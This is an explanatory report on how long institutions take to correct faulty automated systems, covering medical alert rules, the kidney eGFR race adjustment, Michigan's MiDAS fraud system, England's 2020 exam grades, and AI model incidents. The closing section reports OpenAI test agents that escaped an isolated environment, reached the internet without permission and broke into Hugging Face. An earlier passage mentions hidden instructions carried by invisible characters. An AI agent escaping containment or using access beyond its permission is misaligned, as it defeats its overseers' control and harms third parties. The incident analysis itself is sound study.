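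Several of the other rules were probably faulty from the start. Some hospitals' alerts recommended beta-blockers for heart patients but did not appear for those who used timolol, a beta-blocker in eye drops for glaucoma. As in Boston, people noticed unwanted alerts more easily than missing ones. Doctors also received an alert to monitor blood levels of cyclosporine, which is necessary when transplant patients swallow the drug but not when other patients use it as eye drops. Doctors who dismissed the alert typed comments such as "cyclosporine is eye drops!", and the organisation narrowed the rule to forms of the drug that reach the bloodstream. An audit found that a tool for recruiting patients with high blood pressure into a trial had selected people who used minoxidil to regrow their hair. The nine reports describe how people found such errors but not how long it took.

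### The race adjustment in kidney tests

In the alert cases, nobody defended the outdated rule after seeing the problem. The American formula for kidney function took much longer to change, partly because specialists disagreed about whether it was wrong.

Doctors usually use the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. This estimate is called the *estimated glomerular filtration rate*, or eGFR, and a lower number means worse function. The formula is a statistical model with fixed coefficients. An equation published in 1999 raised the result for Black patients by about 21%, and its 2009 successor raised it by 15.9%.

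The increase mattered most at an eGFR of 20. Waiting time is one of the main factors that decide who gets a kidney, and a patient can start to build it up when her eGFR falls to 20, even if she does not yet need dialysis. Suppose a Black patient's eGFR would be 18 without the adjustment. The 2009 equation would raise it to 20.9, too high to qualify. She would have to wait until her unadjusted figure fell to 17.3, or to 16.5 under the 1999 equation. If her kidneys were losing 2 points a year, she would lose about 16 months of waiting time under the later equation and 21 months under the earlier one.

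The evidence for the adjustment was weak from the start, according to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, 2023). The 1999 researchers found that Black patients had more creatinine than White patients with the same measured kidney function. They attributed this to greater muscle mass, but the studies they cited had serious flaws. Study staff had assigned patients to a race by skin color. Later studies found that the equations performed poorly in several African countries, and that the adjustment substantially overestimated kidney function in two groups of people of African ancestry in Europe. From 2012, doctors also had an equation with no race adjustment, which used a different substance in the blood, cystatin C, but it was no more accurate than the creatinine equation and the test was newer.

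The first signal of an error is therefore hard to date, though the institutional response is easier. A strict critic could choose one of the early studies outside the United States, while a defender of the adjustment would deny that there was an error.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | The National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology form a task force |
| 2021 | The task force recommends a new equation without race |
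| 27 July 2022 | The national transplant network bans race-based results for transplant purposes |
| 5 January 2023 | The network orders hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black patients already listed |
| 3 January 2024 | Deadline for hospitals to finish |

The ban came two years after the task force was formed. The task force spent ten months on its review and considered each option's accuracy and its effect on patient care, according to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, an article for pharmacists. It compared 26 approaches, according to *Development and validation of a race-agnostic computable phenotype for kidney health*. Some hospitals stopped using the adjustment before the ban. Northwestern Medicine in Chicago did so on 2 November 2021, almost nine months before the network required it.

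### Reasons for caution and for speed

*Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* (Williams, 2023) gives the most detailed defence of the old formula. Williams argues that the adjustment did not depend on any theory about muscle, because researchers had calculated it from measured kidney function. He also thinks the African results are poor evidence about Black Americans, who have more muscle on average than people in the African countries studied.

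Williams reports that the 2009 equation overestimated kidney function by 3.7 points in Black patients and by 0.5 points in everyone else. The new equation underestimates it by 3.6 points in Black patients and overestimates it by 3.9 points in everyone else. He cites a projection that 5.5 million non-Black adults would lose a kidney disease diagnosis and 4.6 million would move to a milder stage, while about 434,000 Black adults would gain a diagnosis and 584,000 would move to a more severe stage. He prefers separate equations for the two groups.

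These figures give some support to both sides. The old equation overestimated Black patients' kidney function more than other people's, and that error kept them off the waiting list. The new equation underestimates Black patients' kidney function by about as much, and it is less accurate than the old one for everyone else. Correcting one group's disadvantage can create errors elsewhere, so the task force had good reason to check the alternatives before recommending one.

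A lower eGFR can also be worse for the patient. Doctors use it to set doses of some cancer drugs, and an estimate that is too low can lead to too small a dose or exclusion from a trial. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes a simulation with 340 Black patients and ten drugs, in which dropping the race term from the 2009 equation changed the recommendation for up to 18% of the patients. A lower result may also rule someone out as a living kidney donor or lead doctors to avoid some drugs used in medical imaging.

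The case for correcting the error quickly was strongest for transplants. Black Americans are more than three times as likely as White Americans to suffer kidney failure, and they make up about 30% of the waiting list. The average wait is three to five years, so losing a year or two is a serious setback. In *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that only 40.7% of patients survive five years on haemodialysis.

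Concern about cancer doses did not justify keeping an adjustment that delayed access to transplants. Laboratories often printed two results, one for Black patients and one for everyone else, so transplant hospitals could have used the unadjusted result while specialists continued to debate the adjustment's other uses. Whatever the reason, the network's ban applied only to transplant decisions, which shows that an institution can correct a rule for one purpose before settling every other use.

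### Giving patients their waiting time back

The ban prevented new errors but did not help patients whose waiting time had already started too late. They could not recover the lost time under the rules of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national waiting list. In December 2022, its board voted unanimously to change this. Within a year, hospitals had to review their lists, find the supporting evidence and request earlier start dates for the Black patients affected, according to OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*.

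UNOS's *New monitoring data shows kidney policies aimed at reducing health disparities* reported that more than 6,100 patients had received extra time after six months. A national study later counted 21,119. ConsultantLive, a medical news site, reports that the median gain was 1.7 years and that half of the patients gained between 0.9 and 3 years. The longest gain was 21.2 years. In total, the patients recovered 51,061 years, an average of about 2.4 each. This total does not separate the time lost before 2020 from the time lost while institutions were deciding what to do, so it cannot show how much time a faster decision would have saved.

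More waiting time seemed to lead to more transplants. The rate among Black patients rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings just after the policy began and then levelled off, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026). By June 2025, 7,484 of the patients who had gained time had received a kidney, though many would have eventually received one anyway. The rate for other patients did not change significantly. Moving one person up a waiting list moves someone else down, but the total number of transplants was rising during the study, which may have hidden some of that effect.

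Fewer than a third of Black candidates gained any time. Some had never had the relevant test, because doctors first discovered their kidney disease when their kidneys failed. Others had been tested years earlier in a different health system, and their hospital could not find the result or lacked the staff to look for it.

At Northwestern, Obayemi and colleagues followed 274 Black patients whose waiting time might need correcting.

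| Outcome | Patients |
|---|---|
| Gained waiting time | 109 |
| No qualifying test result in the hospital's records | 104 |
| Already off the list for another reason | 26 |
| Already had a transplant | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

Hospital staff spent a year on the search but found usable results for barely half of the patients whose records they still needed to check. Even if the correction itself is simple, an old error is harder to repair because records disappear and patients die.

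### Chatbots with old answers

Chatbots can also give outdated answers. In tests for The Markup's *California colleges spend millions on faulty AI systems* (2026), reporters asked East Los Angeles College's chatbot to name the college's president. It named Alberto Román, who had left in 2025 to become chancellor of the college district. It also gave the wrong hours for the financial aid office.

The chatbot's answers came from a library of questions, not a general-purpose AI model. Staff at the district's nine colleges maintained the library by hand and reviewed it at least once or twice a year. On average, an error lasts for half the time between reviews, which is six months with one review a year and three months with two. The district's chatbots handle 5,000 to 7,000 conversations a month, so many students could see an outdated answer before the next review. For most of them the harm is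 a wasted trip, but an international student told The Markup that he feared wrong advice could put his visa at risk.

The district plans to replace the library with generative AI that takes its answers from college websites and other sites. Santa Monica College already has a chatbot that uses ChatGPT and draws on the college's website. It answered most of the reporters' questions correctly, although it initially left out the campus counselling centre when they asked about mental health. Staff there keep the website up to date, and correcting a page can also correct the chatbot. A college that neglects its web pages would benefit less from the same technology. General-purpose models also learn facts during training that a college cannot edit, so a chatbot could still give an old answer after staff have corrected the page.

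### What shortens the delay

Each rule needs a named owner who is told about changes that could make it outdated. In Boston, amiodarone's code changed and nobody updated the alert that depended on it. Wright and colleagues (2016) recommend software that lists every rule using a code before anyone changes it. Wright and colleagues (2022) recommend automatically messaging the staff who maintain the rules when a new form of an existing drug is added. Such a message could have prompted an owner to check the varenicline rule when the spray entered the database, without needing to see an advertisement.

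Rules could also have an expiry date, after which someone must confirm that they are still correct. This limits how long a forgotten rule can go unexamined. Switching off a medical alert automatically on that date would be dangerous, because another alert would then have stopped without anyone noticing. Instead, the system should remind the rule's owner on that date, then the owner's manager if nobody responds. Prictor suggests that software should also let doctors see the source of a recommendation and how current it is, which would help them judge an old rule while they wait for the owner.

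Staff can find a mismatch sooner by rerunning tests whenever the source of a rule changes than by waiting for a scheduled review. The amiodarone test would have passed every time with a test patient who had the old code 40, because the alert still worked for old records. Only a test patient with the new code and more than a year on the drug would have exposed the fault. Staff also need to test rules they did not mean to change, since the person who edited the lead-test rule had probably intended to edit a different one. Daily counts of alerts would have revealed the lead-test failure quickly, but the slow decline in amiodarone alerts would have been much harder to spot.

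These measures might not have removed the race adjustment sooner. Researchers simplified the kidney equation in 2000, recalibrated it in 2006 and replaced it in 2009, keeping the adjustment each time. The people reviewing the rule knew it treated Black patients differently and believed this made it more accurate. An expiry date would have given them another chance to reconsider, but they would also have needed a reason to change their minds.

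## Does the harm end when the system is stopped?

Switching off a faulty system does not undo its past decisions, just as ending the race adjustment in kidney tests did not restore the waiting time patients had already lost.

Undoing a system's decisions after it is stopped can take days or years. In August 2015 Michigan stopped using a fixed-rule program to accuse unemployed people of fraud, but a court did not approve the final compensation until January 2024. On 17 August 2020 England withdrew exam grades that a statistical model had produced, and schools had the replacements two days later.

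### How Michigan's system found fraud

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, began deciding fraud cases for the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency in October 2013. It followed "logic trees", chains of fixed rules that the agency supplied. Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan wrote in his *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* that MiDAS was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence".

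Some investigations began when an employer objected to a claim. Others began because MiDAS averaged a person's income over a 13-week quarter, much as Robodebt averaged it over a year. Judge Alice Batchelder gives an example in her partial dissent in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), decided by the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan. If a woman received benefits in January and earned $1,300 in a new job in March, MiDAS would record her as earning $100 in every week of the quarter and flag her for possibly hiding January earnings.

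The program then sent her a questionnaire with two questions. The first was whether she had intentionally given false information, and according to Batchelder the program ignored the answer "no". The second was why she had believed she was entitled to benefits, with eight answers to choose from. The list did not include having met the conditions for benefits. Ticking "I needed the money" or failing to reply within ten days led to a finding of fraud. Only "Other" took the case out of the automatic process.

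The US Department of Labor later found that most of the automatic fraud findings involved people who had not replied to a questionnaire. Many of them had little chance to reply, because MiDAS searched up to six years back and so sent questionnaires to old addresses and to online accounts that former claimants had stopped checking.

A fraud finding could carry a penalty of four times the benefits, plus interest of 1% a month. In Batchelder's example, a claimant who had received $400 four years earlier would owe $3,232. The claimant had 30 days to appeal. If she missed the deadline and did not pay, the agency could take her tax refunds and then part of her wages.

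### Allegations and evidence

The best-known account of MiDAS comes from an earlier appeal ruling, the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019). The judges were deciding only whether the claimants' lawsuit could continue, so they had to assume the allegations were true. Later evidence supports some of the allegations better than others.

| Account in the 2019 ruling | Later evidence |
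|---|---|
| No human took part in fraud findings between October 2013 and August 2015 | Of 62,784 findings that nobody appealed, 40,195 came from the computer alone, and an investigator had some part in the rest |
| Benefits stopped as soon as MiDAS found fraud | None of the four remaining plaintiffs lost benefits that she was still receiving; the losses came months or years later |
| Patti Jo Cahoo did not know of the finding until December 2015 | She had deleted some of the agency's emails and left its online letters unread, and may have known earlier |
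| The state's Auditor General found that 93% of some 22,000 findings did not involve fraud | The agency did the review itself, and Batchelder notes that others have questioned the figure |

FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) reported the last correction when the agency announced the results. The agency had upheld 1,462 of 22,427 findings and reversed the other 20,965, according to the Associated Press (2017).

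A larger review gave a lower figure. The State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (August 2017) put the reversal rate at 85% for findings by the computer alone and 44% for those involving an investigator. Human involvement helped, but less than one might expect. Staff often applied the same logic trees, including the rule that failing to respond meant fraud.

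A claimant whose fraud finding was reversed could still owe money. According to the state, most of these claimants had received benefits to which they were not entitled, but had not intended to commit fraud. That claim is hard to reconcile with the State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), which traced 72% of the reversals in one batch to averaged wages, because an average alone cannot prove an overpayment, as in Robodebt. The evidence that the fraud findings were wrong is much stronger than the evidence that the claimants had received the right amount.

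The 2023 ruling protected two of the agency's managers from the lawsuit. The majority held that no earlier case had clearly made the agency's forms unlawful in these circumstances, and did not decide whether they were unlawful. But it also wrote that averaging made no sense, and neither did letting a program decide what a claimant had intended.

### Eight years of repair

The agency's director turned off the automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after staff warned her that MiDAS was finding fraud too often. This limited the harm to new claimants but did not change the debts already on the agency's books.

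| Date | Event | Time since the stop |
|---|---|---|
| August 2015 | The agency turns off automatic fraud findings | – |
| December 2016 | It announces the results of its first review | 16 months |
| February 2017 | It settles a federal lawsuit | 18 months |
| July 2017 | The state drops criminal charges against 186 people | 23 months |
| August 2017 | The agency completes its review, with about 44,000 reversals and $20.8 million in refunds | 2 years |
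| October 2022 | The state agrees to a $20 million settlement in a class action | 7 years 2 months |
| January 2024 | A court gives the settlement final approval | 8 years 5 months |

During the first 18 months, the agency kept collecting. In 2016 it took a tax refund from Hyon Pak over findings that MiDAS made in December 2014. The head of the unit that collected overpayments testified that she had no power to stop collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. If callers wanted to dispute the finding itself, her staff told them to hang up and call customer service.

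The state announced the federal settlement in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (State of Michigan, 2017). According to the U.S. District Court, the state agreed to suspend all collection based on the automated system and to review the findings. On 4 January, four weeks before the announcement, the agency had gone to court to stop Cahoo's bankruptcy from cancelling her debt. About a month after that filing, it sent her a new decision on her case.

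The class action took much longer. Grant Bauserman sued on 9 September 2015 (Michigan Supreme Court docket, 2021), and a lower court dismissed the case in 2017. In July 2022, the Supreme Court ruled that people can usually sue the state for damages when its officers violate their rights under the Michigan constitution (ACLU of Michigan, *State Constitutional Violations by Unemployment Agency*). The parties settled three months later.

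An earlier ruling had already reduced the number of people who could benefit. The Michigan Star's *Michigan Court Approves $20 Million Unemployment Fraud Settlement* (2023) reports that the settlement covered only people from whom the agency first collected money on or after 9 March 2015. Bauserman sued exactly six months after that date, which suggests that a legal time limit had run out for everyone else. People who lost money in the program's first 17 months could get a refund through the agency's review but no share of the settlement.

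About 3,000 people shared the $20 million settlement over Michigan's automated unemployment fraud system, according to Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. The agency estimated that computer errors had led it to wrongly accuse about 40,000 people, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). The terms were good for those who qualified, and the judge called it a "100 percent settlement or better", according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024).

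Nobody has established how much money the agency wrongly took. Jennifer Lord, a lawyer for the claimants, told Michigan Public (2017) that refunds of $21 million were "a drop in the bucket". Batchelder notes that the agency's operating fund grew by $152 million while it used MiDAS, but that sum presumably includes money it was entitled to collect.

### Four days in England

England cancelled its school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. Teachers instead gave each student the grade they thought most likely in each subject, and ranked the students within each grade. Ofqual, the exams regulator, then used a statistical model to align standards between schools (*Student guide to post-16 qualifications results*, Ofqual, 2020). Nearly 40% of the resulting A-level grades were lower than the teachers' grades, according to *The Reversal Gap* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that cites Ofqual's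 interim report.

On 12 August, Ofqual's *Response to the Secretary of State's announcement of 12 August 2020* (2020) described the method as the fairest available. Students received their A-level results the next day, Thursday 13 August. On Monday 17 August, the UK government and Ofqual withdrew them, saying the algorithm had produced anomalies Ofqual had not anticipated. Every student would instead get the higher of the teachers' grade and the model's. The UK government's *Cancellation of GCSEs, AS and A levels in 2020* (2020) records that the revised grades went to schools on 19 August.

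The correction delay was four days if counted from when students opened their results. Ofqual had both the teachers' grades and the model's before then, and could have seen how many the model had lowered. But lower grades alone were not evidence of an error, because Ofqual had expected some teachers to be generous.

The same decision protected younger students. It came three days before their GCSE results were due on 20 August, so they received the higher of the two grades from the start.

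This speed made England's grades less consistent. According to Zinner's summary of Ofqual's later analysis, teachers had graded generously, more so in some subjects than in others. A student whose teachers had graded strictly could lose a university place to one whose teachers had been more generous.

The rule of taking the higher grade added to the inflation. If both grades are right on average and have independent errors with a standard deviation of half a grade, the higher of the two will be too high by about 0.28 of a grade on average. The real errors were not independent, since the model used the teachers' rankings, so this effect was probably smaller. The rule also ensured that no student's grade went down, and so avoided a new round of complaints.

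### What a quick repair requires

England could replace the grades in days because it had kept the teachers' assessments. Ofqual had requested one for each student in each subject (*Executive summary*, 2020). Michigan had no comparable record. To replace an average with real earnings, the agency had to ask employers for week-by-week wage figures, and it often struggled to get them.

But Michigan could have withdrawn the accusation and put the claimant back where she was before MiDAS found fraud, without waiting for the missing wage figures. It eventually did something close to this in the 2017 review, when it reversed findings based on averages unless the employer supplied weekly figures.

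If the agency had withdrawn all 40,195 computer-only findings in August 2015, it would have been right about roughly 34,000 of them, judging by its own later review. It would have wrongly dropped about 6,000, which it could then have investigated individually. It could also have postponed deciding whether each person had been overpaid.

The agency did not know these figures in 2015, but it could have estimated them quickly. A random sample of 400 findings would have given the reversal rate to within about 3.5 percentage points. Instead, the agency reviewed more than 20,000 cases before deciding what to do about the rest, which gave a more precise answer than the decision required.

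Somebody also needs the authority to reverse decisions in bulk. The British government and Ofqual could agree on a new rule and apply it retrospectively, as Ofqual's *Changes to awarding GCSE, AS, A level, EPQ, AEA summer 2020* (2020) set out. In Michigan, people normally had to appeal each finding individually. Of about 67,700 findings, appeals resolved 4,955, or 7%. To reverse the other wrong findings, the agency had to reopen cases that nobody had appealed.

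The last requirement is a way to reach the people affected. Students in England were waiting for their results, and their schools knew how to contact them. Michigan was looking for people who had stopped claiming benefits years before, often using the same addresses that had failed to reach them the first time.

Kristen Mendyk, one of the plaintiffs, had moved before the agency mailed her its fraud findings in late 2013 and early 2014. After reconsidering her case, the agency mailed her the new decision in October 2016, but the post office returned it as undeliverable. Two months later she filed for bankruptcy, and the agency opposed her. In April 2017 she signed a court settlement in which she admitted fraud and agreed to pay $6,793.70, though she maintained in her own lawsuit that she had misreported her wages by mistake.

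Delay makes these requirements harder to meet, as with the kidney patients' missing test results. The English error was four days old when the government acted, whereas some MiDAS findings concerned benefits from several years earlier. A long latent period or correction delay can therefore slow the repair for each person as well as increase the number of people to repay. Even an institution willing to pay may take years to settle individual claims, and some of Horizon's victims were still waiting for compensation in 2026.

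### Harm that a refund cannot undo

Michigan could return a tax refund with interest, but reversing a fraud finding could not restore a lost home. Cahoo alleged that she had been evicted after failing to pay her rent. Three of the four remaining plaintiffs went through bankruptcy. The state dropped criminal charges against 186 people, but they had already lived under threat of prosecution. Michigan's attorney general said the settlement "cannot undo the hardships these residents faced", according to Fox News.

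In England, Ofqual could restore a student's grade, but the student still needed the university to restore a lost place. If the course was already full, the student might have had to wait a year or study elsewhere. A wrong decision becomes harder to reverse once another institution, such as a university, a landlord or a bankruptcy court, has acted on it.

Such harm makes early containment more valuable. If one in fifty of the hypothetical benefits office's wrong cuts led to an eviction, suspending the cuts on the day of the complaint would have prevented about 40 evictions before the correction. The office could have reclaimed the resulting overpayments later, though reclaiming money from poor people can also harm them.

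Michigan's choice in August 2015 was easier, because the state could have suspended collection before reopening any cases and without giving up any valid debt. Those debts would still have been owed a year later, and the agency charged interest on them. A suspension could still have helped many people. In the batch of reversals that the state described in May 2017, it owed a refund in only 13% of cases, often because it had not yet collected anything in the others.

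Mendyk was one of those who had already paid, as the agency had taken $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages. The U.S. District Court says in one passage that these deductions ended in July 2014 and in another that they ended in July 2016. A suspension in August 2015 would have spared her up to eleven months of deductions if the later date is right, but would have come a year too late for her if the earlier one is.

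## How quickly are faulty AI models and agents corrected?

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can change the model for every user at once, without contacting any of them, whereas Michigan had to look for its former claimants one at a time. Developers took between four days and about six weeks to finish correcting the chatbot and coding-assistant faults described below. They usually spent most of that time recognising the fault and finding its cause.

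AI agents leave less time to correct errors than models that only answer questions, because agents act through tools and can finish doing damage before anyone reads the first alert.

### Five ways to correct a model

Training sets a language model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that turn a request into an answer. Developers can change the weights, but changing the text or software around them is quicker. The table lists corrections roughly from fastest to slowest.

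| Correction | What the developer changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| New instructions | The text that accompanies every conversation | The faulty weights, and any service that uses the model without that text |
| Filter | A separate program that blocks some requests or answers | The faulty weights, and anything the filter fails to recognise |
| Rollback | The whole version, back to an earlier one | Any fault that the earlier version shares |
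| Retraining | The weights | Possibly new faults |
| Withdrawal | Nothing, but the model stops running | Whatever the model has already done |

A *system prompt* is text that accompanies every conversation with a model. In September 2024 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, changed this text to instruct Claude 3.5 Sonnet to give the date its training data ended when users asked about later events, and not to call those events unverified. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) suggests that the model's earlier answers may have confused people. The model still knew nothing about the events. A new system prompt can also cause a fault. In May 2025, one led xAI's chatbot Grok to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

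Microsoft's engineers realised that invisible characters in a request could carry hidden instructions to a model. According to Chen and colleagues, the engineers then added a simple filter that deletes those characters before the model reads the request. Filters can also fail, and in 3.8% of the severe incidents at Microsoft, a content filter either let harmful material through or blocked something legitimate.

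Rolling back an update removes its improvements along with the fault. Retraining can keep the improvements, but the new version has to go through the whole release process. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, first trains a model on examples of good answers. It then has the model write its own answers, scores these with several *reward signals*, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks that follow, including automated tests, sessions with expert testers, safety tests and a trial with a small number of users. If the fault came from the mix of reward signals, the developer has to change the mix and repeat all these steps.

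Switching a model off is technically simple, but everyone who relies on it loses the service. After a research model took part in a cyberattack in July 2026, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it (OpenAI, 2026). No customer had used the model, so the decision was easier than it would be for a public product.

None of these corrections works fully once a developer has published a model's weights for anyone to download. The developer can release a better version and delete the old file from its website, but it cannot delete other people's copies or make those people install the new version. Some of them will also have retrained their copies, and each altered copy may need its own correction. After OpenAI rolled back a faulty ChatGPT update in 2025, the Marketing AI Institute quoted the commentator Roetzer, who pointed out that nobody could do the same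 with an open model. But people with their own copies can keep using the old version when an update turns out to be bad.

### OpenAI's flattering update

That ChatGPT update changed GPT-4o, one of the chatbot's models. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's account of the update includes the dates.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
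|---|---|
| Before release | Some expert testers say that the model feels slightly off |
| 24 April | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
| 25 April | The release is complete |
| 27 April | OpenAI recognises the fault and changes the system prompt late that night |
| 28 April | OpenAI begins a rollback, which takes about 24 hours |

The episode lasted about five days. OpenAI contained much of the harm with new instructions within hours of recognizing the problem, and the rollback followed a day or two later. The company spread the rollback over 24 hours to avoid causing new problems, a sensible precaution given the damage a hasty fix did to Knight Capital.

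The automated tests missed the fault because none of them measured flattery. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk before, but their research on it was not yet part of the release process. The expert testers had no instructions to look for flattery either, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style.

The trial with users missed the fault and even counted in the update's favor. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the new signal probably rewarded agreement. The trial then measured, in effect, whether people liked the result, and a test that relies on the same evidence as the training is unlikely to reveal flaws in that evidence.

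OpenAI weighed the update's good scores against a few testers' unease and released it, which it has since called the wrong decision. If the testers' comments count as the first signal, there was no latent period, and postponing the release would have prevented all of the harm. But vague unease is weak evidence, and a company that stopped for every such comment would release very little. OpenAI could have responded by testing specifically for flattery, and it began adding such a test to its process after the rollback.

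Five days is a short correction time by the standards of Robodebt or Horizon, but many more people were exposed. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week. If the update had seriously harmed one user in 100,000, it would have harmed 5,000 people in a full week. The true figure is unknown. After the rollback, OpenAI still planned to revise its training methods and system prompts to discourage flattery.

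### Anthropic's three infrastructure faults

In August and September 2025, three faults in the servers and software that run Claude made its answers worse for some users, although nobody had changed the models' weights. The dates come from Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

| Fault | Start | Correction | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Fix released on 4 September and complete on Anthropic's own platform by 16 September | 30 to 42 days |
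| Stray characters appeared in answers | 25 August | Rollback on 2 September | 8 days |
| The software sometimes discarded the likeliest next word | 25 or 26 August | Rollback on 4 September for one model and 12 September for another | 9 to 18 days |

The misdirected requests went to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long documents. At first this affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work across servers, and two days later the share reached 16% in the worst hour. If the number of requests was steady and the share averaged more than 3.2% over the last six days before the fix, those six days produced more misdirected requests than the first 24 days. Some users were also affected much more than others, because a person whose request had gone to the wrong server would probably be sent there again.

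A wrong setting caused the stray characters, occasionally putting Thai or Chinese text in answers to English questions. In December 2024, engineers had noticed a problem similar to the discarded words and worked around it. In August they rewrote the code and, believing they had removed the cause, took out the workaround. This exposed a deeper bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips.

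Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not investigate until late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Anthropic corrected the misdirection of requests about a month after the first complaints. The early complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual ones. If each affected answer were equally bad, then by Halme and Koivunen's rule for detection delay, an alarm that monitored average quality would need about 400 times as much data to detect a fault affecting 0.8% of requests as one affecting 16%.

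Anthropic gives several reasons why its tests missed the faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its test scores hardly changed. Each fault also had different symptoms on different types of hardware, and together they looked like random variation. Privacy rules limited when engineers could read users' conversations, which made it harder to reproduce the problems users reported. Relaxing those rules would probably have shortened the delay, but it would also have reduced privacy for every user, including the large majority whom the faults didn't affect.

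Anthropic announced on 12 September, in its status notice *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes of the incident and put mitigations in place. It marked the incident as resolved on 17 September. The fix for misdirected requests was due to reach all customers on Amazon's cloud service by 18 September, so the date a company gives for the end of an incident can depend on which customers it counts.

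### The same company six months later

After these faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on the systems that customers use. In March and April 2026, three more changes made its programming assistant, Claude Code, worse. They lasted 34, 15 and four days, according to the dates in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

The longest-lasting fault began on 4 March, when Anthropic reduced how much reasoning Claude Code did by default because long pauses had made the program appear frozen. Users soon complained that it seemed less intelligent. Anthropic first made the setting easier to find, but most people left it at the default. The company reversed the change on 7 April. Its engineers knew what they had changed, so the delay came from deciding whether the users were right.

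The 15-day fault was a bug in how Claude Code cleared its old reasoning. To save time and money, it was supposed to clear that reasoning once when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead it kept clearing its reasoning for the rest of the session, so it no longer had a record of why it had done things. The bug passed human and automated reviews, as well as several kinds of automated test. It appeared only in sessions left idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder for Anthropic's staff to reproduce. They took more than a week to find the cause.

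The four-day fault was a system prompt that limited the length of Claude's answers. Several weeks of tests had found no problem. Engineers then removed the prompt's lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. They reversed the change in the next release.

The four-day correction suggests that a developer can act quickly when it has a test that isolates the cause. Anthropic's task was also easier because engineers were already investigating the other complaints. InfoQ (2026) reports that some users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's first response, which implied that nothing was wrong. Anthropic later reset every subscriber's usage limit as a small compensation, but this did not make up for the hours programmers had lost.

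### How long cloud engineers take

Companies choose which faults to describe in public, so these accounts may not be typical. Chen and colleagues had access to Microsoft's internal records for June 2020 to February 2024. On average, generative-AI incidents took 72% longer to mitigate than incidents in other cloud services (1.12 units of time versus 0.65). People's reports revealed 38.3% of the generative-AI incidents.

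Microsoft's policy kept the real times secret, so a unit could be an hour or a day, but the ratio between AI services and other services is still informative. AI incidents took longer whichever remedy the engineers used, so a preference for slow remedies cannot explain the whole gap. The mix of remedies did contribute, because improvised remedies, which were relatively quick, ended 54.7% of incidents in other services but only 22.4% in AI services.

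Incidents that monitors detected ended sooner than those that people reported. An automatic alert often identifies the failing service and links to instructions for fixing it, whereas a user who receives a nonsensical answer can't tell whether the cause is a worn-out chip, a wrong setting, a bug or their own request. Monitors may also be better at finding faults that are easy to fix anyway, so adding monitors might not shorten the remaining delays as much as the comparison suggests.

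False alarms also made up a larger share of the monitors' reports for AI services (11.0%) than elsewhere (3.8%). Almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and their monitoring has probably improved since 2024. Sidhu and colleagues describe how AI companies now check conversations in layers, with fast filters during the conversation, slower programs that re-examine suspicious exchanges, and periodic reviews of the logs. Each layer can catch what the others miss, but it also sends more alerts to the same people.

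### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents a test of hacking skill, parts of which were possibly unsolvable, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. To measure what the models could do without the safeguards that its public products use, OpenAI had switched those safeguards off for the test. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's August technical report.

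| Date in 2026 | Event | Days until OpenAI made the connection |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | 55 |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a hacking test, and they decide that it need not stop | 23 |
| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI takes the compromised software offline and starts closing the routes that agents had used | 15 |
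| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | 13 |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet by a new route | 12 |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 9 to 7 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible | 4 |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data | 3 |
| 19 July | A new alert reaches OpenAI | 1 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and stops the tests | 0 |

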